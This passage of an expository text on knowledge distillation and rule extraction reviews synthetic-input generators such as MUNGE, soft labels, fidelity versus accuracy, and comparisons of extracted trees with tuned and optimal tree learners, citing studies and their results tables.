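1. Take a case $e$ and find its nearest neighbour $e'$, the case whose features are closest to its own.
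2. Go through the features one at a time, and with probability $p$ change feature $a$ in both cases.
3. To change it, draw a new $e_a$ from a normal distribution with mean $e'_a$ and standard deviation $|e_a - e'_a|/s$, and a new $e'_a$ from one with mean $e_a$ and the same standard deviation.
4. Move on to the next case. When every case has had its turn, the altered copy is one batch of synthetic inputs.
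5. Start again from a fresh copy for each further batch.

If a patient has a cholesterol of 240, the nearest neighbour has 220, and $s$ is 2, the standard deviation is 10. The patient then gets a new value near 220, and the neighbour gets one near 240. Because the two patients were already similar, the new combinations of values are usually plausible.

In the earlier example of a telephone line with five pairs of readings that always match, TREPAN's independent draws kept all the pairs intact only once in 32 attempts. If a line differs from its nearest neighbour in only one pair, MUNGE produces a possible line when it changes both readings of that pair or neither. With $p = 0.5$, and ignoring the added noise, that happens half the time. However, the results are very sensitive to $p$ and $s$, according to the blog post.

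### Which synthetic inputs help most

Two later studies compared MUNGE with other generators. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, compressed a random forest of 500 trees into a single tree. They compared MUNGE with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate cases that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Both generators learned only from the forest's own training cases. The scores below are accuracy in per cent for the Higgs data (particle physics) and AUC for the other datasets. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

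| Data set and training cases | Direct learning | Forest's labels, real cases | Forest's labels, MUNGE inputs | Forest's labels, GAN inputs | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, 1,000 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Higgs, 100,000 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 72.6 |
| MAGIC (telescope), 10,000 | 0.785 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.935 |
| Evergreen (web pages), 5,000 | 0.731 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.889 |

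On the Higgs data, the forest's labels for the real cases improved accuracy by less than a percentage point, and most of the gain came from synthetic inputs. This is because each training case appears in the samples of about 63% of the trees, and a fully grown tree reproduces the recorded label of every case it was trained on. At least 63% of the vote therefore goes to the recorded label, even when that label is wrong, so relabelling the real cases changes almost none of their classes. The vote reflects what the trees have learned from neighbouring cases only when the input is new. (The paper's text gives 68.5%, not 69.6%, for the GAN on the larger Higgs set.)

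The large gains in AUC from relabelling are partly due to the tree learner's default settings, which Liu and colleagues left unchanged. These settings grow a tree until its leaves are pure. A tree grown this way on 0-or-1 labels can output only 0 or 1, so it can't rank the cases within a class, while a tree trained on the forest's probabilities can. The lack of pruning also hurt the trees trained directly on noisy labels. A single tree also isn't always readable, since one grown without limit on 900,000 synthetic inputs may have hundreds of thousands of leaves.

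Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, ran a broader comparison on 30 data sets. Their teachers were ensembles, often of more than 100 models. The students were single neural networks, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees (sequences of trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). For each data set, the researchers kept the student that did best on validation data.

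They describe MUNGE as a rough form of Gibbs sampling, a way of redrawing one feature at a time given all the others, and they built a more careful version. A network estimates, for example, how cholesterol is distributed among patients of a given age, sex and blood pressure. The sampler starts from a real patient, redraws the cholesterol from that distribution, and goes on to the next feature until it has redrawn them all. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

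| How the student learned | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 82.85 | 80.80 |
| Teacher's probabilities, real cases only | 83.89 | 81.39 |
| MUNGE inputs, teacher's chosen class | 83.57 | 81.04 |
| MUNGE inputs, teacher's probabilities | 83.72 | 82.80 |
| GAN inputs, teacher's probabilities | 83.17 | 82.26 |
| Gibbs inputs (one round), teacher's probabilities | 84.21 | 82.88 |
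| Teacher | 84.40 | 83.84 |

Here MUNGE did better than the GAN, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found, so neither generator is better in general. The differences are small. The two MUNGE methods are the same procedure on tasks with numerical targets, yet they scored 88.99 and 88.88 there, so a difference of about 0.1 can arise by chance. The Gibbs students' advantage over direct learning was significant on tasks with more than two classes ($p = 0.005$) and borderline on tasks with two ($p = 0.051$). They failed to beat direct learning only where the teacher was no better than the best directly trained model.

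Fakoor and colleagues also explain why synthetic inputs can help at all. A student that learns from the teacher's labels for the original cases pays twice for the accidents of the sample, once when the teacher learns from it and again when the student does. More inputs reduce the second cost. Let $D_p$ be the average difference between student and teacher on real cases, $D_{\text{emp}}$ the difference on the $m$ synthetic inputs, $p$ the distribution of real cases and $q$ that of synthetic ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

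$$D_p \le D_{\text{emp}} + \sqrt{\frac{V - \log\delta}{m}} + \lVert p - q\rVert_1$$

where $V$ depends on how flexible the student is. Generating more inputs shrinks the middle term towards zero and leaves the last one, the mismatch between real and synthetic cases, as it was. This is the trade-off that Craven met on the telephone data. It also explains why more rounds of Gibbs sampling didn't keep improving the students, since each round carries the inputs further from the real patients they started from.

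### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

In 2014, Ba and Caruana used compression to study why deep networks, which have several hidden layers, were more accurate than shallow ones. Nobody knew whether shallow networks were unable to represent the better functions or whether training failed to find them. Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks both on the original labels and on the outputs of an ensemble of deep convolutional networks. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at many positions, which suits images and sound. The table gives error rates in per cent for recognising speech sounds (the TIMIT recordings) and objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10).

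| Model | TIMIT | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow network, original labels | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Same shallow network, imitating the ensemble | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Single deep convolutional network | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| Ensemble | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On both tasks, imitation closed about 70% of the gap between the shallow network and the ensemble. The shallow networks could therefore represent a much better function than the one they had learned directly.

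The CIFAR-10 result is confounded because the directly trained network was trained on 50,000 labelled photographs, while the student was trained on these and a million more unlabelled photographs from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. These extra real images gave the student more information about what photographs look like, so its advantage can't be credited entirely to the teacher's way of generalising. The TIMIT result is cleaner. Ba and Caruana had no further recordings from the same source, so they discarded the labels of the 1.1 million training points and had the ensemble relabel them. The student's error rate was still 3.6 points lower.

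Even on TIMIT, the teacher contributed something besides the recordings, because engineers had designed its convolutional layers to suit speech. The largest shallow network had no such layers but gained much of their benefit by imitating the teacher. Ba and Caruana concluded that if a shallow network can represent the better function, a better training method should be able to find it from the original data, which partly favours the sceptic. They considered it awkward to have to train through a teacher.

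### Soft labels

In both experiments the students learned from soft labels, meaning the teacher's class probabilities or scores, as opposed to its single chosen class. Suppose a network looks at a handwritten 3 that is nearly closed on the left and gives it scores of 6 for "3", 3 for "8" and −1 for "1". The usual formula turns scores $z_j$ into probabilities:

$$q_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

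At a temperature $T$ of 1, the probabilities are 0.952, 0.047 and 0.001. A hard label would be just "3". The soft label also shows that this 3 resembles an 8 far more than a 1, so the student can learn about 8s from a picture of a 3. Raising the temperature to 3 makes this similarity easier to learn from, because the probabilities become 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. Training on soft labels this way is now usually called knowledge distillation.

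Ba and Caruana trained the student on the teacher's scores, which keep more detail than the probabilities calculated from them. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 produce the same probabilities as scores of −10, 0 and 10, although the teacher has treated the two cases differently. Ba and Caruana give several reasons why a teacher's outputs can be easier to learn from than the original labels. The teacher may have smoothed out labelling errors, and it spreads its uncertainty over several classes in difficult cases. The original labels may also depend on things missing from the inputs, such as a test result that the doctor saw but the database lacks. The teacher's outputs depend only on the inputs, so the student doesn't have to fit differences it could never predict.

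### Why good probabilities reduce variance

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, made part of this argument exact. Take a patient whose true chance of heart disease is 70%, and a student that predicts 70%. The standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome, which is 0.36 if the patient turns out to be ill and 1.20 if not. The student's prediction is perfect in both cases, but its measured loss depends on luck. Weighting the two losses by the true probabilities gives

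$$0.7 \times 0.36 + 0.3 \times 1.20 \approx 0.61$$

whatever happens to this patient. Both ways of scoring have the same average, and only the hard label adds noise. For any fixed student $f$ and $N$ training cases, the difference in variance between the two measured losses is

$$\mathbb{V}[\hat R_{\text{hard}}] - \mathbb{V}[\hat R_{\text{soft}}] = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathbb{V}_{y\mid x}\,\ell(y,f(x))\right] \ge 0$$

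where $\ell$ is the loss on one case. The right-hand side is the average variation in loss among cases with identical features. It vanishes if the features settle the outcome, so soft labels reduce variance most where outcomes are hardest to predict. In a simulation with known probabilities, Menon and colleagues found that true soft labels helped most when training cases were few.

A teacher that supplies true probabilities already knows the law, however. In the terms of the data processing inequality, it is an outside signal, and it's no surprise that its student does better. A teacher trained on records has only estimates $p^t(x)$ of the true probabilities $p^*(x)$. For such a teacher, Menon and colleagues bound the gap between the student's measured loss $\tilde R$ and its true expected loss $R$:

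$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\big[p^t(x)^\top \ell(f(x))\big] + O\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert p^t(x) - p^*(x)\rVert\big)^2$$

More cases shrink the variance term but don't reduce the teacher's errors. The proof also assumes that teacher and student learn from separate samples, so it doesn't cover a tree and a network trained on the same 273 heart patients. In that case, the teacher helps only if it has pooled similar patients well enough that its estimates are closer to the truth than the diagnoses themselves.

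According to this account, a teacher's probabilities matter more than its accuracy. Menon and colleagues tested this by distorting a teacher's confidence without changing which class it rated most likely. This left the teacher's accuracy unchanged but made its students worse. They also trained teachers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. Decision trees behaved similarly. On artificial data with a chessboard pattern, the best teacher for a four-level tree was a six-level tree. Trees with seven or eight levels could represent the pattern more closely, but they were worse teachers because they varied too much from one sample to the next.

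### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, returned to the purpose TREPAN had served, which was to obtain a model that people can follow. Like Craven, they argued that the lower tests in a tree see too few cases and overfit. Each test in their tree takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and sends a case to the right with probability

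$$p_i(x) = \sigma(x \cdot w_i + b_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the squashing function that network units use. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts every test and every leaf at once, so the learner isn't greedy. To stop it from ignoring whole branches, Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for tests that send nearly everything one way.

They trained such trees with and without a teacher, and their teacher-trained trees learned from a mixture of true labels and the network's probabilities.

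| Data set | Tree, true labels (%) | Tree with teacher (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 |
| Connect4 (outcome of a game) | 78.63 | 80.60 | not given |
| Letter (features of printed capitals) | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 |

These gains of two to three points come close to isolating the effect of soft labels, because both conditions used the same kind of tree and Frosst and Hinton describe synthetic inputs only as a possibility. The tree kept about half the network's advantage on the digits and a sixth of it on the letters. Frosst and Hinton don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the smaller gains are harder to judge.

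A reader follows one classification in an eight-level tree by looking at eight pictures of weights, some of which are easy to interpret. One test near the bottom of a smaller digit tree separates 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. In the Connect4 tree, the first test separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, and Frosst and Hinton say this taught them something about the game. They don't report whether a tree trained without the network makes the same split, so the network may have contributed nothing to this observation.

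### Students that do not match their teachers

A more accurate student is not necessarily a good copy of its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity separately from accuracy, starting with a case where copying succeeded. They trained a small network on only 200 handwritten digits, and it reached 84% to 86% accuracy. It then labelled the full 60,000 training digits and up to about 700,000 further images of characters, and they trained a second network of the same design on those labels. This student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test digits and matched its accuracy to within chance. From hundreds of thousands of labels, the student learned what its teacher had learned from 200 examples and nothing more.

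With a larger network on CIFAR-100, fidelity stayed far below 99% even though student and teacher had the same architecture. The student was initially more accurate than its teacher, but when Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images from a GAN, it agreed with the teacher more often and became less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together, because the student had more to gain by copying it. Even so, the methods of altering images that produced the most accurate students were not the ones that produced the most faithful students.

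A lack of capacity can't explain the low fidelity, since a student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle match it exactly. Making the student larger hardly helped, and the problem also appeared with another architecture, a much larger image collection and film reviews. Stanton and colleagues attribute much of the problem to optimisation. Training doesn't find weights that match the teacher, and the student disagrees with the teacher even on its training examples.

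Stanton and colleagues also point out that high agreement can mislead, because two accurate models often agree just by both being right. They therefore compared how often each student agreed with its own teacher to how often a student of an independently trained teacher did. The same caution applies to TREPAN's 94.1% fidelity on the heart data. If the tree (81.8% accurate) and the network (84.5%) had made unrelated errors, they would still have agreed on about 72% of patients, and on more if some patients are hard for any model. Comparing the network with a tree extracted from a second, separately trained network would show how much of the agreement is specific to the first network.

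### When a student needs no teacher

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) examined whether distillation still helps once data and computation are plentiful. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, they fitted a formula that predicts a student's performance from the computation spent on teacher and student. If a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats direct training up to an amount of computation that grows with the size of the student. If the teacher would have to be trained for only one student, direct training is the better use of the same computation. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, summarise the finding as showing that, with enough data, even the best choice of teacher gives the student no advantage.

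Xie and colleagues propose that a teacher makes learning faster without changing where it ends. They prove this for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. The teacher sees all the features $x_i$ of each case, and the student sees only some of them, $v_i$. For a fixed set of records, a few lines of algebra show why both kinds of label lead to the same student. The teacher's best fit $\hat y_i$ to the labels $y_i$ satisfies

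$$\sum_i x_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i) = 0$$

A student trained on targets $t_i$ ends at the weights $\gamma$ that satisfy

$$\sum_i v_i\,\big(t_i - h(v_i^\top\gamma)\big) = 0$$

where $h$ turns the weighted sum into a prediction. The targets matter only through the total $\sum_i v_i t_i$. Because the student's features are among the teacher's, the teacher's equation makes that total the same for $t_i = y_i$ and $t_i = \hat y_i$. The teacher's labels are less noisy, so training in small random steps settles down sooner, and the advantage grows with the variance of the original labels. With GPT-2 language models, too, distilled students reached a given loss in fewer steps, especially on text that was hard to predict.

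This is the sceptic's argument in its clearest form, since learning from the teacher only saves time. But it holds only if the student learns from the same cases as the teacher, with no synthetic inputs, and its training always reaches the one best fit. Rule extraction doesn't meet these conditions. A greedy tree learner isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, and different labels can lead it to a different tree. Xie and colleagues note that training with more complicated models may get stuck at poor solutions. The scaling laws don't settle the case of the heart patients either, because they describe how to divide a budget of computation, while someone with 303 records has computation to spare and can't get more patients.

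### Teachers with knowledge from elsewhere

All the teachers so far learned from the task's own data, apart from what their designers built in. TabPFN, a model for data in tables that first appeared in 2022, is a different kind of teacher. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a later version, a transformer that its developers trained on a huge variety of artificial tables. Given all the labelled patients in the heart data and a new one, it predicts the new patient's diagnosis without further training. On small and medium-sized classification tasks in a public benchmark, it beat XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, at default settings on every data set.

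The model is slow to run, so Prior Labs built an engine that distils it into a small neural network or an ensemble of trees for each data set. On the company's internal benchmark of tables with fewer than 10,000 rows, both kinds of student outperformed boosted trees trained directly on the data, even when the boosted trees were tuned for an hour. Studies have reported similar gains from distillation since 2006, but this teacher was pretrained on other tables. The evidence is hard to assess because the engine is proprietary and Prior Labs doesn't explain how it chooses inputs or labels. *TabPFN-3* (2026) applies the engine to a newer model and reports that the students keep most of that model's predictive performance. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) also distils pretrained tabular models into boosted trees.

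What such a teacher adds depends on its training data. The standard TabPFN-2.5 was trained only on artificial tables, so it has no facts about hearts. It learned the kinds of relations that the generator's designers expected to be common in tables. This learned inductive bias can help a student use more of the information in 303 records, but it doesn't increase the information they contain. A second version was trained further on 43 real data sets, which could include relations that also hold among heart patients.

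A language model can bring in facts more directly. *TabDistill* (2025) produces small networks for tasks with few labelled examples, using either TabPFN or the language model T0pp as the teacher. For T0pp, it rewrites each row as sentences that name every column and its value. T0pp can therefore draw on whatever its training text contained about a word such as "cholesterol", whereas TabPFN receives only a column of numbers. *TabDistill* then trains the small network further on the labelled examples.

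Rules extracted from a pretrained teacher may contain knowledge that the patients' records lack, so they are harder to interpret as findings about those patients. If a tree splits first on cholesterol, the 303 records may support that choice, or it may come from the teacher's earlier training. To find out which, a researcher would have to extract a second tree from a teacher trained only on the records.

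## Comparisons with stronger ways of learning directly from data

An extracted tree may be more accurate than a C4.5 tree only because C4.5 is a weak baseline. C4.5 and similar learners can overfit when cases are few, especially at default settings, and their greedy search can miss a good tree. Tuning can reduce overfitting, for example by choosing the tree size that works best on held-back cases. Avoiding the limits of greedy search requires a different kind of learner, one that searches all small trees for the best. If either remedy made direct learning as accurate as extraction, a network would not be needed to get a good tree.

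### Changing only the labels

The TREPAN experiments did not include a simple control in which the same learner is trained on the same cases with only the labels changed to the network's. Later methods come closer to this control. In *NeC4.5*, Zhou and Jiang (2004) trained an ensemble of neural networks, replaced the recorded labels with the ensemble's, added extra cases that the ensemble had labelled, and grew a C4.5 tree on this data. They found that these trees can generalise better than ordinary C4.5 trees.

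Onaci, Vidrighin and colleagues, in *Enhancing Classifiers through Neural Network Ensembles*, tested a related method of Zhou's on five data sets. Their main comparison left out the extra cases, so only the labels differed. The ensemble had 11 bagged networks. One data set, the Cleveland heart data, had five diagnostic classes instead of two, which makes the task much harder. The table shows percentage error rates averaged over 100 runs.

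| Data set | C4.5, recorded labels | C4.5, ensemble's labels | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 39.38 | 36.70 | 35.25 |
| Heart disease | 47.35 | 45.56 | 42.02 |
| Diabetes | 26.58 | 24.88 | 23.73 |
| Breast cancer | 5.81 | 5.11 | 3.31 |
| Cars | 8.85 | 7.20 | 0.66 |

Relabelling reduced C4.5's error on all five data sets and closed between a fifth (cars) and two thirds (liver disorders) of the gap between C4.5 and the ensemble. Relabelling can work here because the networks' training stopped early, so they did not memorise every recorded label. Liu and colleagues used fully grown forests, which memorised most of the labels, and relabelling the real cases then changed very little.

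Some of these gains, such as the 0.7-point gain on the breast cancer data, are about as large as chance variation. When Onaci and colleagues reran plain C4.5 alongside two other kinds of ensemble, its error on that data set was 5.20% and 5.45%, compared with 5.81% here. The gain on the liver data is more convincing because it was at least two points with all three ensembles.

The method also failed badly once, when relabelling with an ensemble built by boosting raised C4.5's error on the car data from 8.82% to 20.29%. Onaci and colleagues attribute the failure to the ensemble, which often had only one or two members. But the ensemble's own error was just 2.35%, so poor labels do not easily explain C4.5's much higher error.

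### Choosing which inputs to label

In *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015), Junqué de Fortuny and Martens generate new inputs near the training cases that the black-box model labels with low confidence, then have the model label them. They extracted trees and rules from neural networks, random forests and support vector machines on 25 data sets. The extracted models were significantly more accurate than those from traditional rule learners. In *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (2021), Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm object that this comparison didn't control the size of the directly learned models. The extracted models were similar in size to the directly learned ones, but both could be larger than a reader would want.

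Ulf Johansson and colleagues had the oracle label the cases that the tree would later classify, a technique they call oracle coaching. For example, a hospital that already has test results for next week's hundred patients could use a random forest to diagnose them, then grow a tree from those diagnoses and the old records. *One Tree to Explain Them All* reports an evaluation on 30 data sets, using trees from J48, a version of C4.5, and trees evolved by genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate trees. Coached trees were significantly more accurate than trees built from the training data alone, and as accurate as the random forest.

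That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because a tree with enough leaves can reproduce the forest's answers for all hundred patients and so match its accuracy on them. That match doesn't establish how well the tree would diagnose the following week's patients. The coached tree also had an advantage over the directly learned one besides the forest's labels, because its training data included the new patients' features.

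Bastani, Kim and Bastani (*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, 2017) generate new inputs at every branch, as TREPAN does. They model the training cases as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and draw inputs from the part of the mixture that reaches the branch. They compared their trees with CART's on five data sets, each with a forest and a network as the oracle, and on two control tasks. Their trees were closer to the oracle in all 12 comparisons. On the three medical data sets, their trees scored 0.003 to 0.082 higher in F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that are correctly identified.

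These comparisons measure fidelity, so they cannot show that extraction gives more accurate trees. In their main example, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a forest that predicted diabetes risk with an F1 of only 0.24. A tree that copied this forest perfectly would predict diabetes risk just as poorly.

The tree was still informative. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classified patients as low-risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who could have advised them on reducing their risk. The records were consistent with this, since patients in this group who had no earlier visit had a higher risk than those who had one. The pattern was in the records as well as in the forest, so a tree learned directly from the records might also have revealed it.

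### Tuned learners with the same size limit

Arzamasov and colleagues tried to compare extraction fairly with direct learning. By their count, only five of 21 earlier extraction methods had been more accurate than direct learning in their original papers. The count leaves out TREPAN, although Craven and Shavlik did compare accuracy. Four of the five, including Domingos's CMM and the method of Junqué de Fortuny and Martens, were tested without limiting the size of the readable model or tuning the direct learner. The fifth was tested only on data from computer experiments, where the distribution of inputs is known rather than estimated.

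Their own comparison covered 30 data sets, each split 25 times into training and test cases, with 100 or 400 for training. The oracles were random forests and boosted trees. For each extracted tree, they generated inputs until the real and synthetic cases totaled 100,000. In one version, they used cross-validation to choose the number of leaves, from 2 to 128, and did not let the extracted tree have more leaves than the directly learned one. In another, they limited both trees to eight leaves.

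Almost every way of generating inputs improved accuracy over an untuned tree learner. With 400 training cases and a tuned or size-limited learner, several of them, including those modelled on TREPAN, CMM and *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction*, tended to produce worse trees than learning directly from the data. At least some of the advantage reported in earlier studies may therefore have come from weak baselines.

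Arzamasov and colleagues borrowed only TREPAN's way of drawing each feature separately, so this was not a test of TREPAN itself. They generated all the inputs before growing a tree, whereas TREPAN draws new ones at each branch. Their trees also did not use TREPAN's tests that count how many of a set of conditions an input meets.

Four generators did improve on the stronger baselines, and all of them stay close to real cases:

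- Kernel density estimation (KDE) takes a real patient and changes all the features slightly at random.
- A variant picks a random point within a small ball around a real patient.
- MUNGE alters a patient's features using those of the nearest neighbour.
- SMOTE picks a point between a patient and one of several near neighbours.

These methods largely preserve the dependence between features that TREPAN loses by drawing each feature separately. With KDE, the extracted trees closed between 20% and 60% of the accuracy gap between the directly learned trees and the oracle. With a forest as the oracle and 400 training cases, the extracted tree beat the tuned tree in 479 of 750 runs, tied in 64 and lost in 207. RIPPER, which learns if-then rules, did better with the oracle's help in 490 runs and worse in 258. Extraction from a good oracle therefore helps on average, even compared with a tuned learner,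 but on any single data set there is a substantial chance that learning directly does better.

A further experiment separates the effect of the labels from that of the inputs. The task was subgroup discovery, in which the learner looks for one rule that picks out a large group with an unusually high share of positive cases. If the rule covers $n$ of $N$ cases, and $n^+$ and $N^+$ are the numbers of positives among them, its score is

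$$\text{WRAcc} = \frac{n}{N}\left(\frac{n^+}{n} - \frac{N^+}{N}\right)$$

Suppose half of 300 patients are ill, and a rule picks out 60, of whom 45 are ill. Its score is $0.2 \times (0.75 - 0.5) = 0.05$, or 5%. The table gives average scores in per cent for one search method, with boosted trees as the oracle.

| What the learner received | 100 training cases | 400 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases, recorded labels | 7.5 | 8.9 |
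| Real cases, oracle's probabilities | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Also inputs drawn uniformly at random | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Also inputs from clusters, as Bastani and colleagues draw them | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Also inputs with separately drawn features, as in TREPAN | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Also inputs from KDE | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Also further real cases without their labels | 8.2 | 9.3 |

The oracle's probabilities for the real cases gave about half the improvement that KDE achieved. Unrealistic inputs more than cancelled this gain, although the same oracle labelled them. Further real cases helped most, even though they never outnumbered the KDE inputs. They show which combinations of features occur in practice, which neither the oracle nor the training records fully show.

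All the oracles in these experiments were ensembles of trees, so extraction can beat a tuned learner without a neural network. The experiments do not show whether a network would have been a better or worse oracle on the same data.

### Searching for the best small tree

Tuning does not replace the greedy search. An early alternative was T2, a learner of two-level trees that Craven considered when he looked for guarantees for TREPAN. According to *Theory and applications of agnostic PAC-learning with small decision trees*, no other learner in practical use at the time had such a guarantee. The researchers also used T2 to check whether two levels were enough. If even the best two-level tree performs badly, two levels are too few, and a better search among trees of that size would not help.

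Newer methods allow deeper trees. GOSDT, which Lin and colleagues published in 2020, looks for the tree with the lowest total of errors and a charge for size:

$$\frac{\text{errors}}{m} + \lambda \times \text{leaves}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each leaf. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

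GOSDT uses branch and bound, which can prove a tree optimal without building every alternative. Suppose the best tree found so far misclassifies 45 of 300 patients and has six leaves, so its objective value is $0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21$. The search then reaches a partly built tree whose two finished leaves already misclassify 60 patients. Those leaves alone contribute $0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22$, and adding leaves elsewhere cannot lower that total. The search can therefore discard every tree that contains them.

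Even so, the search can take very long, as the hardness results for learning small trees suggest. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are $30 \times 29^2 \times 28^4$, or about 15.5 billion, ways to choose the tests in a full three-level tree. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) presents a compromise called SPLIT. It considers all combinations of tests down to a chosen depth, called the lookahead depth, and uses a greedy learner to complete each branch below it. This takes advantage of greedy choices doing less harm near the leaves than at the root. If only the top two levels need a full search, the number of combinations falls to 25,230.

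A purely greedy learner fails on the light bulb that depends on three of 30 switches, but a learner with lookahead can succeed. A search that chooses the first two levels of tests jointly will at some point try two of the connected switches. The third switch then predicts the bulb perfectly on every branch, so greedy selection picks it, and the completed tree makes no errors. The search needs no network, though it does need enough examples to tell this tree from accidental matches. With four connected switches, it would have to choose the first three levels jointly.

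An ensemble can also speed up such a search without supplying any labels. Cholesterol might take 150 different values among 303 patients, which gives 149 possible cut-offs for a test. A boosted ensemble trained on the same patients might use only ten of those cut-offs, and the search could be restricted to those ten. The search would still score every tree against the recorded diagnoses, so the tree would not be trained on the ensemble's mistaken diagnoses. But the search would miss the best tree if the ensemble left out a cut-off that tree needs.

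### Whether a simple accurate model usually exists

A better search helps only if a good small tree exists. Bastani and colleagues assume that choosing an interpretable model often means sacrificing accuracy. Cynthia Rudin disputes this. In 2019 she argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She and her colleagues maintain that many data sets have a simple model about as accurate as the best complex one.

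They reason that very different models often predict almost equally well, especially when chance plays a large part in the outcome. If two patients have the same test results but different diagnoses, no model can get both right, and many models may come close to the highest accuracy that the features allow. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read.

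Several results support the argument for tabular data. Holte (1993) tested single-feature rules on 16 commonly used data sets and found them only slightly less accurate than more complex models. Craven and Jackson's checklists and the pruned trees of Vidal and colleagues also performed about as well as more complex models, although Vidal and colleagues used small forests, and larger ones might have been harder to match.

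Successful extraction is evidence for Rudin's side. If a small tree extracted from a network predicts well on new patients, then a small accurate tree exists, and a learner trained directly on the data with the same kinds of test could in principle have found it. But the records may not be enough to identify that tree, because many other small trees may fit the training cases equally well and predict worse on new patients.

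The argument is weakest for images, sound and raw text, where a single input value, such as a pixel, has little meaning. A handwritten 3 shifted two pixels to the left is still a 3, but many tests on individual pixels now give different results. Even Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, which weigh all the pixels at every test, were about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than their network on handwritten digits.

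Large gaps also occur on tabular data. On the car data, C4.5 had an error of 8.85% and the network ensemble had 0.66%. Part of that gap comes from the choice of readable learner, since PART, which learns rules, had an error of 4.87% with the same recorded labels. An optimal tree learner might have narrowed the gap further or shown that no small tree is accurate enough, but Onaci and colleagues did not try one.

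### An optimal learner with and without an oracle

The decisive comparison would train an optimal tree learner twice on the same cases, once with the recorded labels and once with the trained network's labels, and test both trees on new cases. Zhou and Jiang, Onaci and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues, and Arzamasov and colleagues all used greedy learners, so their results don't show how much of extraction's advantage would remain with an optimal one.

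The first tree is optimal, so with the same size limit and no penalty per leaf, no other tree can match the recorded labels of the training cases better. If the second tree did better on new patients, the oracle's labels would have helped by keeping it from fitting chance patterns in the records, not by guiding the search to a closer fit.

An optimal search leaves plenty of room for such help, because it considers so many trees that some will fit the accidents well. If $|H|$ is the number of possible trees and $m$ the number of training cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every tree satisfies

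$$|\text{true error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For full three-level trees on 30 yes-or-no features, with either class at each of the eight leaves, $|H|$ is about $4 \times 10^{12}$. With 273 patients and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.24, so a tree with a training error of 15% could have a true error as high as 39% and still satisfy the bound. The actual difference between training and true error would usually be much smaller, but an optimal learner can't rely on training error alone with so few cases.

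The oracle's advantage should therefore depend on how noisy the labels are. The light bulb's labels contain no errors, and every wrong three-level tree misclassifies at least an eighth of the switch settings. A few hundred examples are almost always enough for a full search to find a right tree, so an oracle wouldn't improve the result. With heart disease, similar patients can have different diagnoses, so an oracle that has averaged over many patients could help even an optimal learner. A larger penalty per leaf also protects against fitting chance patterns, so the comparison would have to tune that penalty separately for each set of labels.

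## Experiments where the true law is known

Nobody knows the exact relation between a patient's test results and heart disease, so researchers can score a tree on new patients but can't compare it with the true relation. In physics they can do both, by generating data from a known law, training a network on the data, and checking whether they can extract the same law from the network.

The readable model in these experiments is a formula. Symbolic regression searches mathematical expressions for a compact one that fits the data. The search is hard because the number of possible expressions grows rapidly with their length. With 15 symbols, there are about $6 \times 10^{11}$ strings of length ten, and each symbol added to the string multiplies that number by 15. Many programs therefore use genetic programming, applied here to formulas instead of trees, and *VERaiPHY* (2026) describes it as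 widely used for this kind of modelling.

### Testing for symmetry with a network

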